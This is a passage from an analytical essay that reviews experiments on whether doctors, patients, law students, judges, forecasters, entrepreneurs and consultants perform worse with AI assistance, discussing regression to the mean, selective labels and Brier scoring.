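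Everett and colleagues attribute their better results to the chatbot's design, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. That is plausible, but their doctors also had more experience with such tools than those in Goh and colleagues' trial.

Losses were more common among medical students. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year students rank possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot, and rank them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, or 14%. Both groups reported being more influenced by the AI than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so how influenced students felt did not indicate whether the AI had helped or harmed their accuracy.

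The students with the lowest initial accuracy improved most, but this is weak evidence that chatbots help weak students more. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and students whose first ranking was right had no room to improve. Each student also did only one case, which is too little to classify the 26 who got worse as users harmed by the chatbot.

### Members of the public

Doctors know which symptoms matter and can often recognise an implausible diagnosis. Most patients can't do either, and they may ask a chatbot for advice before they see a doctor. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied how well this works in an experiment with 1,298 people in Britain (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Nature Medicine, February 2026).

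According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*, participants read everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or chest pain during pregnancy. They had to say what the illness might be and whether to treat it at home, see a doctor, go to an emergency department or call an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other method. Most of the control group used a search engine.

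| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| People using a chatbot | 34.5 at most | about 43 |
| Control group | 47 | about 43 |

News reports often stressed that the chatbots did better alone than people did using them. That gap reflects a gain people missed rather than harm from the chatbots. The computer scientist Ute Schmid told heise online that the gap was somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models had probably written the queries for the chatbots-alone test.

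Schmid's criticism does not affect the comparison with the control group, which shows the harm. People using a chatbot were at least 12.5 percentage points less likely to name a relevant condition than people using their usual methods. The researchers assigned the groups at random, and the difference was statistically significant, so this is good evidence that the chatbots made people worse at this part of the task. Kallus's bounds imply that, ignoring sampling error, at least one answer in eight was wrong with a chatbot but would have been right without it.

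However, the control group used search engines and other ordinary methods, so the result shows that chatbots were worse than those methods, not that they were worse than no help. Chatbots also made no difference to whether people chose the right action. Choosing the right action probably matters more to a patient than naming the illness, because someone who goes to hospital with the wrong diagnosis in mind will still see a doctor.

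The chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them a scenario directly, but only 65% to 73% of the time in conversations with participants. People often gave incomplete information or revealed it gradually, according to lead researcher Adam Mahdi in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. A manual inspection of 30 conversations, described by Nature Asia (2026), confirmed this and found that the chatbots also sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information.

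The rate of naming a relevant condition fell by at least another 30 points from the chatbot's answers to the participants'. Many participants had a relevant condition on their screen and did not report it. A chatbot may mention several possible illnesses, and a person without medical training has little basis for choosing among them.

Small differences in wording could greatly change GPT-4o's advice. Two participants describing the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote of suddenly developing the worst headache ever, and GPT-4o correctly advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. Science News notes that this advice could kill a patient.

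A doctor would normally ask a patient with a headache whether it came on suddenly. A patient who doesn't know to mention this needs a chatbot that asks. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests of medical chatbots usually skip this questioning by starting from a well-described case. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases.

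The published comparison is between groups, so it can't show which chatbot users would have done better with a search engine, though those with less medical knowledge might be the worst affected.

### Do newer chatbots solve the problem?

The three chatbots in the Oxford study date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. But the old models could already name a relevant condition in nearly every scenario, so more medical knowledge alone would not have helped much. Newer models could still do better by asking the right questions and giving clearer advice.

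Tests in 2026 have given some reason for concern, though they did not involve real users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of written cases that were clear emergencies, and care that was too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of the test accounts for some of the failures, so such results reveal less about the model than they appear to.

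Even a perfect test of the chatbot alone would not show whether people do better or worse with it than without it. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted the difficulties that real people had.

A larger trial in China has a more suitable design. The registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned people to use either the language model DeepSeek or a search engine, and planned to compare their answers with a first guess made without help. That first guess is the unassisted baseline the Oxford study lacked. With it, the researchers can count how many people abandoned a right answer after consulting the chatbot and how many did so after using the search engine.

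## Which law students, lawyers and judges do worse with AI?

None of the experiments below shows that a particular student, lawyer or judge does worse with AI than without it. The most suggestive evidence of harm concerns law students who wrote something good and then revised it with AI. Most legal experiments give each participant only a few tasks, and legal work seldom has a known right answer to check against, as a medical diagnosis usually does. A memo's quality depends on who grades it, and a judge who demands bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released without it.

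### Did GPT-4 make the best students worse?

An early and widely reported experiment seemed to show that AI helps weak law students and harms strong ones. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) compared law students' exam results with and without GPT-4. The model improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions. Students at the bottom of the class improved greatly, while those at the top did worse.

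The 48 students, all at the University of Minnesota, took one exam without AI and then, after some training in prompting GPT-4, another with it. According to news reports, scores rose by 45 for students at the bottom and fell by about 20 for those at the top, but the unit differs between reports. Legal Cheek's *High flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI* (2023) gives percentages, and Practice Source gives percentage points. For a student who scores 40 out of 100 without AI, a 45% gain means a score of 58, while a gain of 45 percentage points means a score of 85.

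Whatever the unit, regression to the mean could explain much of the loss. If the exam without AI both identified the top students and served as their baseline, the comparison has the same flaw as the mammography reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues. For a hypothetical class where AI affects nobody, the table gives the average class percentile of the students who came in the top and bottom fifths on the first exam.

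| Correlation between the two exams | Top fifth, first exam | Top fifth, second exam | Bottom fifth, first exam | Bottom fifth, second exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90 | 78 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 62 | 10 | 38 |

If the reported figures were class percentiles, a correlation of 0.5 between students' scores with and without GPT-4 would be enough to produce the whole loss of 20 at the top. It would not explain the gain of 45 at the bottom, because the bottom fifth would rise by only 40 places even if exam results were pure luck. GPT-4 therefore probably did help the weakest students. If it also helped everyone a little, luck would have to account for a fall of more than 20 at the top, which would require a lower correlation. Effort is another possible explanation for the fall. According to Practice Source, the unassisted scores came from the students' actual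 exams, and good students may have tried harder on those than in an experiment.

The loss could also plausibly be real. When Choi and Schwarcz had GPT-4 sit the exams alone with basic prompts, it performed like a mediocre student. Students who relied heavily on its answers would move towards that level, which would raise weak students' scores and lower strong students' scores. Luck changes how students rank but leaves the gaps between their scores about as wide as before, whereas reliance on the same AI should narrow them. With the best prompts, GPT-4 alone beat the average student, with or without AI, so the top students might have lost less if they had prompted it better.

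The paper acknowledges limitations in how it measured the effect of skill. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), which reports the next experiment by the same authors and a colleague, cites the exam study in its introduction as an example of research with imperfectly matched treatment and control groups.

### Randomised trials with legal tasks

In the next experiment, a randomised trial, 60 Minnesota students each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work: drafting a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. Each student had GPT-4 for two tasks and worked alone on the other two, and the graders didn't know which were which.

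GPT-4 made little difference to quality. The average effect ranged from −0.07 to +0.24 on a four-point grading scale, depending on the task. The Hindu reports that only the improvement in contracts was statistically significant. The time savings were more consistent, at 12% to 32%.

Where GPT-4 improved quality, it helped the weaker students most. Choi and colleagues judged each student's skill by the tasks that student did without AI. For students who used GPT-4 on the contract, the skill score therefore excludes the contract grade, as in split sampling. But students in the comparison group wrote the contract without AI, so their contract grades may count towards their skill scores. If so, doing unusually badly on the contract would lower a student's skill score, and GPT-4 users with similar scores would look better by comparison. Among students with high skill scores, the same error would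 make GPT-4 look less helpful than it was, or even harmful. Leaving the task being compared out of everyone's skill score would avoid this error.

A follow-up study, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), tested two newer tools, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students at two law schools each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two with neither. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The o1-preview model made the analysis deeper, and Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations (invented facts or sources).

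In a podcast interview, the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz later said that GPT-4 had helped weaker participants and hurt others, but that the newer tools helped everyone, including high performers. "Everyone" must mean students at every skill level, on average, because two tasks per tool are far too few to rule out that some of the 127 students did worse.

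The change fits the switching formula given earlier, since a more accurate AI contradicts fewer of a strong student's right answers. But the results would also look like this if GPT-4 had never harmed the top students.

### Strong drafts that got worse

The same law school ran another trial in autumn 2025 to test whether AI weakens people's own legal reasoning. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz recruited about 100 second- and third-year students and randomly assigned them to two groups. The trial used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a legal problem about servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the trial's four stages.

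| Stage | Time limit (minutes) | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo summarising the law from five sources | 75 | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions, closed book | 10 | No AI | No AI |
| Write a memo applying the law to new facts, with their own summary to hand | 60 | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 | Gemini | Gemini |

In the first stage, the AI group uploaded the sources, asked Gemini for a summary of the rule, checked the summary against the sources and asked follow-up questions. Bednar and colleagues expected these students to write better summaries but struggle once they could no longer use Gemini, because they would have learned less of the law.

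As predicted, the AI group finished faster, and its summaries were 50% to 70% better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Contrary to the prediction, the students who had used AI earlier wrote better memos than the control group in the third stage, when nobody had AI. The advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first-stage summaries. Schwarcz concludes that Gemini had helped students understand the law better.

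This result could reflect better understanding or just better notes. Everyone could consult their own summary in the third stage, so students in the AI group were still working from a document that Gemini had helped to write. A good summary would help even a student who had learned nothing extra from producing it. The closed-book questions test understanding more directly, but there were only six, too few to measure it very precisely. The researchers concluded that early use of AI had not reduced comprehension. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports their overall view that AI in itself neither damages nor promotes independent reasoning.

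A reader of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, commenting on *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), objected that the control group had too little time to read properly. Someone, apparently Schwarcz, replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, that the researchers had tested the time limit in advance, and that the control group used 69.46 of its 75 minutes on average, which he took as a sign that the students had enough time. But that average could just as easily support the objection, because it is so close to the limit that many students probably worked until time ran out. Some of Gemini's benefit may therefore have come from saving time. That would still help a lawyer with a deadline, but the benefit might be smaller for a lawyer without one.

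The sign of harm came in the last stage, when students revised their memos with Gemini. Bednar and colleagues expected this to improve every memo, and the weak ones most. The weaker memos did improve, but the stronger ones often got slightly worse.

Schwarcz's explanation, which he calls speculation, is that the students deferred too much to Gemini when they were least able to check its edits. They had 20 minutes left at the end of a demanding three-hour experiment. The edits may have changed the meaning of a sentence or made it less precise, and a tired writer can miss such changes in her own work because she already knows what she meant to say.

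Regression to the mean is a problem here too. If two gradings of the same memo correlate at 0.8, the memos ranked in the top fifth by the first grading would score about 0.28 standard deviations lower on the second, even if the text were unchanged. Since the reported decline was modest, luck in grading could explain much of it. Researchers could check this by grading every draft twice and using split sampling.

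The students' grades suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. Midwest Frontier AI reports that revising with Gemini brought the students closer to the average without changing their overall ranking. Luck in grading would tend to change the ranking and leave the spread of grades about as wide as before.

The trial also had no group that revised without AI. Tired students might have made good memos worse even without Gemini, so we can't tell how much of the decline it caused. Comparing the revisions with the original drafts is still useful, because it shows which students would have done better to leave their memos alone. But each student revised only one memo, and one strong memo doesn't prove that its author is usually a strong writer, so the trial shows at most harm to a group of good drafts.

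All of these participants were students. Schwarcz would like to repeat the work with experienced lawyers, but says he would need about 100 of them for three hours each, which is expensive. He reasonably expects them to benefit more from AI than juniors because they are better at judging its output, but this hasn't been tested.

### Scoring a judge when some outcomes are missing

Measuring how well judges decide raises a different problem. At a bail hearing in the United States, a judge may release someone on a promise to return to court or require money first. Researchers can later check whether a person released on a promise came back and whether he committed a new crime, but they can't find out what a person required to pay bail would have done without it. They call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they see.

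The missing outcomes make it impossible to calculate a judge's error rate directly. She can err by releasing someone who goes on to misbehave or by requiring bail from someone who would have behaved anyway, and nobody can count errors of the second kind.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* shows that researchers can still measure the effect of assistance if they randomise which cases come with the AI's recommendation. In this invented example, each column covers 1,000 cases.

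| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 560 | 520 |
| Released and misbehaved | 140 | 130 |
| Bail required, outcome unknown | 300 | 350 |

Let B be the number of people in every 1,000 who would behave if released. Nobody knows B, but random assignment makes it the same in both columns, apart from chance. Without AI, the judge requires bail from B − 560 people who would have behaved, so her errors number 140 + (B − 560), or B − 420. With AI, they number 130 + (B − 520), or B − 390. When one total is subtracted from the other, B cancels out, and the judge makes 30 more errors per 1,000 cases with the AI. In general:

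change in errors = change in (released and misbehaved) − change in (released and behaved)

In this example, the judge's error rate without AI could be anywhere from 14% to 44%, but using AI certainly lowers her accuracy by three percentage points. Fewer of the people she released misbehaved when she used AI, so someone who looked only at misconduct would wrongly conclude that it had helped her.

The method requires that the AI affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. This condition would fail if, say, judges told defendants that a computer had rated them dangerous, and some then behaved differently. The calculation above also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Anyone who thinks needless bail is the worse error can give it more weight, and B still cancels out.

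### Bail judges with a risk score

Researchers applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The aid was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple formula that uses age and roughly eight facts about criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that, to assign cases at random, a court employee numbered them in the order they arrived, and each case's number determined whether the judge got the PSA.

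In the later analysis of 1,891 cases, judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they could not see it and 75.5% when they could. Judges were about as harsh either way, requiring cash bail from 25.2% of people without the recommendation and 25.6% with it.

The judges' accuracy also stayed about the same with the PSA as without it for each kind of misconduct. A rough calculation from the number of cases gives each comparison a margin of error of 5 to 7 percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate average loss of accuracy. Some judges could also have become less accurate even if the average did not change.

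The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges. It recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, and too many of those recommendations were for people who would have behaved if released. A large language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse. The judges rejected about a quarter of the recommendations they saw, which may have kept a less accurate aid from making their decisions worse.

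### Judges who overrule the algorithm

Overruling an algorithm is wise only if the judge has information that it lacks. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), divides what judges add into useful information and noise. A judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo that appears in no database. She may also be tired, or put too much weight on how the defendant behaves in court. The algorithms leave room for improvement. Studies of six tools used before trial have found that, when a random person who misbehaves is compared with a random person who doesn't, the tool gives the first a higher risk score 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

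Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in a 2023 working paper that about 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking but uninformative events.

Studies of this kind get around the missing outcomes by using the fact that courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 people, of whom 6 misbehave, and a lenient one releases 80, of whom 12 misbehave. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, then 6 of the 20 extra people, or 30%, misbehave, and these are people the strict judge would have detained. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two judges differ in leniency and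 not in whom they consider risky.

This is the only study here that scores judges individually, but it compares them with the algorithm, not with their own unaided decisions. A judge who overrides the algorithm poorly may still decide better than she would without it, because she follows it in her other cases. So the 90% figure is not an estimate of how many judges AI harms.

It also seems to conflict with the Dane County result, where the algorithm alone did worse than the judges. The courts, tools and methods all differed, and the Dane County comparison covers every decision, including those where judge and algorithm agreed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. They found substantial gaps in research on how responses vary from judge to judge, and little evidence on when overruling the scores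 helps.

### A chatbot for 1,559 judges

The largest experiment on judges using generative AI, a newer technology than risk scores, took place in Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups. The first got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and court rulings, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course.

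Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. Districts where more judges had received both the tool and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written opinions rose slightly.

These results give no sign that JudgeGPT made judges worse on average. But the court records count resolved cases and appeals by district, not by judge, so they can't show whether some judges slowed down or made worse decisions while their colleagues improved. Appeals are also an imperfect measure of error, because a losing party may accept a wrong ruling if an appeal costs too much, or may appeal a correct one.

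Written opinions, by contrast, each have a named author, and Mehmood and colleagues had examples from before and after the experiment began. They measured the opinions in several ways, including readability and a quality score from a language model that experts had validated. The specific training steered judges towards using JudgeGPT to polish and summarise text, and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, where its mistakes are harder to catch. That is sensible advice for avoiding invented law, but polishing is also the task on which the strongest Minnesota memos seemed to get worse. A small average improvement in opinions could hide the same loss among the judges who already wrote best.

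## Which forecasters and business decision-makers do worse with AI?

Few experiments have tested forecasters with AI assistance, and none has shown that a particular forecaster does worse with it. Forecasting should be a good field for finding people whom AI harms, because forecasters always learn whether they were right, unlike judges setting bail. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June will know in June whether it did. An AI also can't have memorised the answer, because nobody knows it yet. There is better evidence of harm in business, where struggling entrepreneurs in Kenya did worse with an AI adviser, and management consultants did worse with AI on a case chosen so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

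### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two events that don't. Her squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, so her Brier score is 0.49/3, or 0.163. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes reference scores from 2024 of 0.096 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), 0.121 for the general public, and 0.122 to 0.136 for leading language models.

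The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster gives it r, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first part is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for giving a forecast that differs from the true probability. Suppose she would have given 70% to events that do have a 70% chance, and an AI persuades her to give 80% instead. This worsens her score by 0.01 per question on average. But the higher forecast improves her score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so the AI's bad advice will look good on most questions. Even if she made this mistake every time and researchers knew both of her forecasts, they would need about 340 questions for the average loss to reach twice its standard error.

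### A good assistant and a deliberately poor one

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran the first large experiment in November 2023 and reported it in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). They analysed forecasts from 991 online participants, who predicted six quantities about five weeks ahead, including a stock index, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, and the dollar's value in roubles. Because the forecasts were amounts rather than probabilities, the researchers scored them by their distance from the true value instead of using the Brier score.

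One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on the habits of superforecasters. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that would not make forecasts. When the researchers asked the second group's assistant directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the first group's assistant.

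The table gives each group's error in standardised units. The last two columns use the median on each question, which extreme answers barely affect.

| Group | Mean error, six questions | Mean error without bitcoin question | Median error, six questions | Median error without bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
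| Poor assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Both assistants reduced the mean error, by 24% and 28%. The poor one did at least as well as the good one because of a single question about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power behind the currency. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price, which is a far smaller number. Users of the poor assistant gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced the mean error by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

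The last column contains a possible sign of harm. Without the bitcoin question, users of the poor assistant did better than the control group on the mean but significantly worse on the median. Perhaps the assistant prevented some wild guesses while making the more sensible forecasters less accurate. However, Schoenegger and colleagues dropped the question only after seeing the results, so this evidence is tentative and needs follow-up.

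The experiment also had no group without a chatbot. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that even the good assistant could have made people do worse than they would have alone, although they think this is unlikely.

They found almost exactly the same gain among more and less skilled forecasters. They measured skill on separate questions, so regression to the mean should not have distorted the comparison. But the measure was crude, since it relied on three quick probability forecasts and participants' guesses about what others would predict. In the control group, the more skilled half's average error was only 0.06 lower than the other half's, which could be chance. If the measure hardly predicts accuracy, it can't show much about whether accurate forecasters benefit less from AI or do worse with it.

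### A pilot in which nine forecasters did badly

Little research has followed. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field by Xu and colleagues (2026), covers only two experiments on people who forecast with a language model's help: Schoenegger and colleagues' study, published in a journal in 2025, and a small pilot.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot in which 78 people worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without. Each team got ten questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, and each member entered their own forecast. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it.

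| Group | Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | | 0.055 |

The nine people who used the AI to check a guess did much worse than people without AI, and worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The average for all 42 people with AI doesn't show this, because at about 0.136 it was slightly better than the average for the 35 without it.

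Ming chose the three groups after the experiment and warns that comparisons between them are not causal. People who use an AI only to confirm their guesses may be worse forecasters to begin with. Ming also does not report whether the participants were sorted by someone who already knew their scores.

Something may be wrong with the data or the scoring, so the nine bad results are weak evidence of harm until the planned replication is done. Judging by the confidence interval, the 35 people without AI typically scored within about 0.009 of their group's average. Luck alone should spread scores over ten questions far more widely. For example, a well-calibrated forecaster who always answers 82% or 18% has an expected score of about 0.148 and would typically score about 0.08 above or below it. Ming also excluded one participant for a Brier score below zero, which is impossible because the score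 is an average of squares.

Identifying a forecaster who does worse with AI would require having each person forecast many questions both with and without it. Neither experiment did this, though forecasting sites have enough questions to do so.

### Who forecasts better now, people or AI?

Who can be harmed depends partly on how accurate the person is compared with the AI, and this has changed quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters on the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots, which are AI systems that forecast on their own. The professionals led by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last two leads are far too small to be statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every bot.

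The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. This is a fair objection to the claim of parity with the best human forecasters, but it matters less when comparing AI with everyone else. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* reports that one bot came 33rd in a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament with 1,130 human entrants, but also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions.

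With yes-or-no answers, someone who can't tell good advice from bad is harmed whenever the AI is less accurate than she is. Forecasters have more protection, because they can move part of the way towards the AI's number. Let H be a forecaster's unassisted Brier score, A the AI's score, and D the average squared gap between their forecasts. If she always moves a fraction w of the way towards the AI, then

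assisted score = (1 − w)H + wA − w(1 − w)D

Lower scores are better, so the last term is a bonus for combining two different views. Some algebra shows that the AI harms her only if

A − H > (1 − w)D

Suppose a superforecaster scores 0.096 and an AI scores 0.122, as in the 2024 figures, and their forecasts always differ by 20 percentage points, so D is 0.04. If she moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's forecasts, her score improves slightly, to 0.095. If she moves halfway, it worsens to 0.099. If the AI were as accurate as she is, moving halfway would improve her score to 0.086, and no partial move could make it worse.

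So even a professional forecaster runs little risk of doing worse if she gives a good current AI's forecasts the same weight on every question. She could still do worse if she shifts further toward the AI's forecast on questions where it is wrong, or if she treats the AI's answer as a reason to be surer of her own guess. The latter resembles Ming's description of the nine who did badly.

Company forecasts also raise the question of whether people should adjust the AI's numbers at all. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large field experiment on retail demand in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast was for the near future. Human adjustments made the AI's forecasts worse in those conditions, but this doesn't mean that people forecast worse with AI than they would have without it.

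### Weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya

Forecasters can copy a number from an AI, but a business owner has to decide which advice suits her business and then carry it out. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They randomly chose which ones got access to a business adviser built on GPT-4, then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

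Otis and colleagues found no clear average effect. But when they split the entrepreneurs by how well their businesses had done before the experiment, the low performers with the AI adviser did about 8% worse than those without it, while the high performers did just over 15% better. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that the gain "may" have been over 15%.

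Regression to the mean is much less of a problem here than in the mammography and law school studies. The adviser was assigned at random, so regression to the mean affects both groups equally and cancels out when researchers compare the low performers in each. The result is fairly good evidence that AI made a group of people worse at a real task over time, though it can't show which of the low performers lost money because of the adviser.

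Otis and colleagues found that the weaker entrepreneurs did worse because of which advice they chose to act on. The two groups' questions, and the advice they received, did not account for the difference. ICTworks, apparently describing an earlier version of the study, reports that the weaker entrepreneurs asked for help with harder problems, which the AI may not have been able to solve. Otis and colleagues have since rejected this explanation.

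That is plausible, because a chatbot can produce ten suggestions in a few seconds, but the owner has to choose among them. If three would help her and the rest would waste money, whether she benefits depends on her judgement. An owner with poor judgement might end up worse off than if she had changed nothing.

However, the weaker entrepreneurs may have judged the advice as well as the others did but had less room for error, since similar advice can help one business and hurt another. A shop with healthy margins might gain customers by cutting its prices, while a shop that barely covers its costs might lose money on every sale. The experiment randomly assigned who got the adviser but not which suggestions people followed, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. A follow-up could help some low performers choose among the AI's suggestions. If poor selection is the cause, their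 losses should shrink.

### Consultants on a case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that had circulated since 2023. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. Some did creative product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. Others analysed a business case that the researchers had designed for GPT-4 to get wrong, in which the right answer required combining a spreadsheet with interviews.

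On the business case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. The average loss is about 19 percentage points. This experiment had a group without AI, unlike the medical trials with planted errors, so the loss shows that consultants did worse with AI than without it. Kallus's bounds imply that, ignoring sampling error, GPT-4 changed between 19% and 35% of the answers from right to wrong. If it always suggested the wrong answer and helped nobody get the right one, it misled about 23% of the consultants who would otherwise have been right.

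But this was only one task, and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 would fail at it. On the other tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more work, finished it 25.1% faster and produced results that were 40% better in quality. Whether a consultant does worse with AI over a normal month depends on how often she gets tasks that it fails at, and on whether she recognises them. MIT Sloan reports that the limits of GPT-4's abilities were not obvious even to these highly skilled workers.

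Schoenegger and colleagues note that weaker consultants gained more from GPT-4 than stronger ones did, whereas weaker entrepreneurs in Kenya did worse with AI. The consultants had clear instructions, and GPT-4 could do much of the writing, so weak consultants could hand over more of their work. The entrepreneurs still had to choose a plan and make it succeed.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the case it got wrong. A later trial at BCG found that AI can help even with problems it can't solve alone, though it used different tasks and so is not a replication. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data science problems that were outside their own skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it on all three tasks. Most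 consultants in the first experiment could solve the case alone, so GPT-4 could lead many of them away from a right answer. Those in the later trial were working outside their expertise, and probably far fewer of them would have been right without ChatGPT.

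## Who gets worse at the task once the AI is taken away?

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that the consultants who solved data science problems with ChatGPT in Wiles and colleagues' trial did not keep their new abilities once they lost access to it. Returning to their starting level did not harm them, but some people who work with an AI for a while may end up worse at working alone than if they had never had it, because they lose a skill through lack of practice or never learn it.

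Studies of assisted decisions can miss this harm, or even make it look like a benefit. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases alone and 84% with an AI. A year later, her accuracy alone has fallen to 74%, but with the AI it is still 84%. The effect of assistance has risen from +4 to +10 points, so the AI looks more useful, but only because she has got worse without it. Her patients are no worse off while the AI works well, but they are at risk when it is unavailable, or when it is wrong and she has to notice.

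To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to measure unassisted performance before and after a period of AI use. Studies of learners also need a comparison group of similar students who practised alone, because a student who improves with an AI might have improved more without it.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

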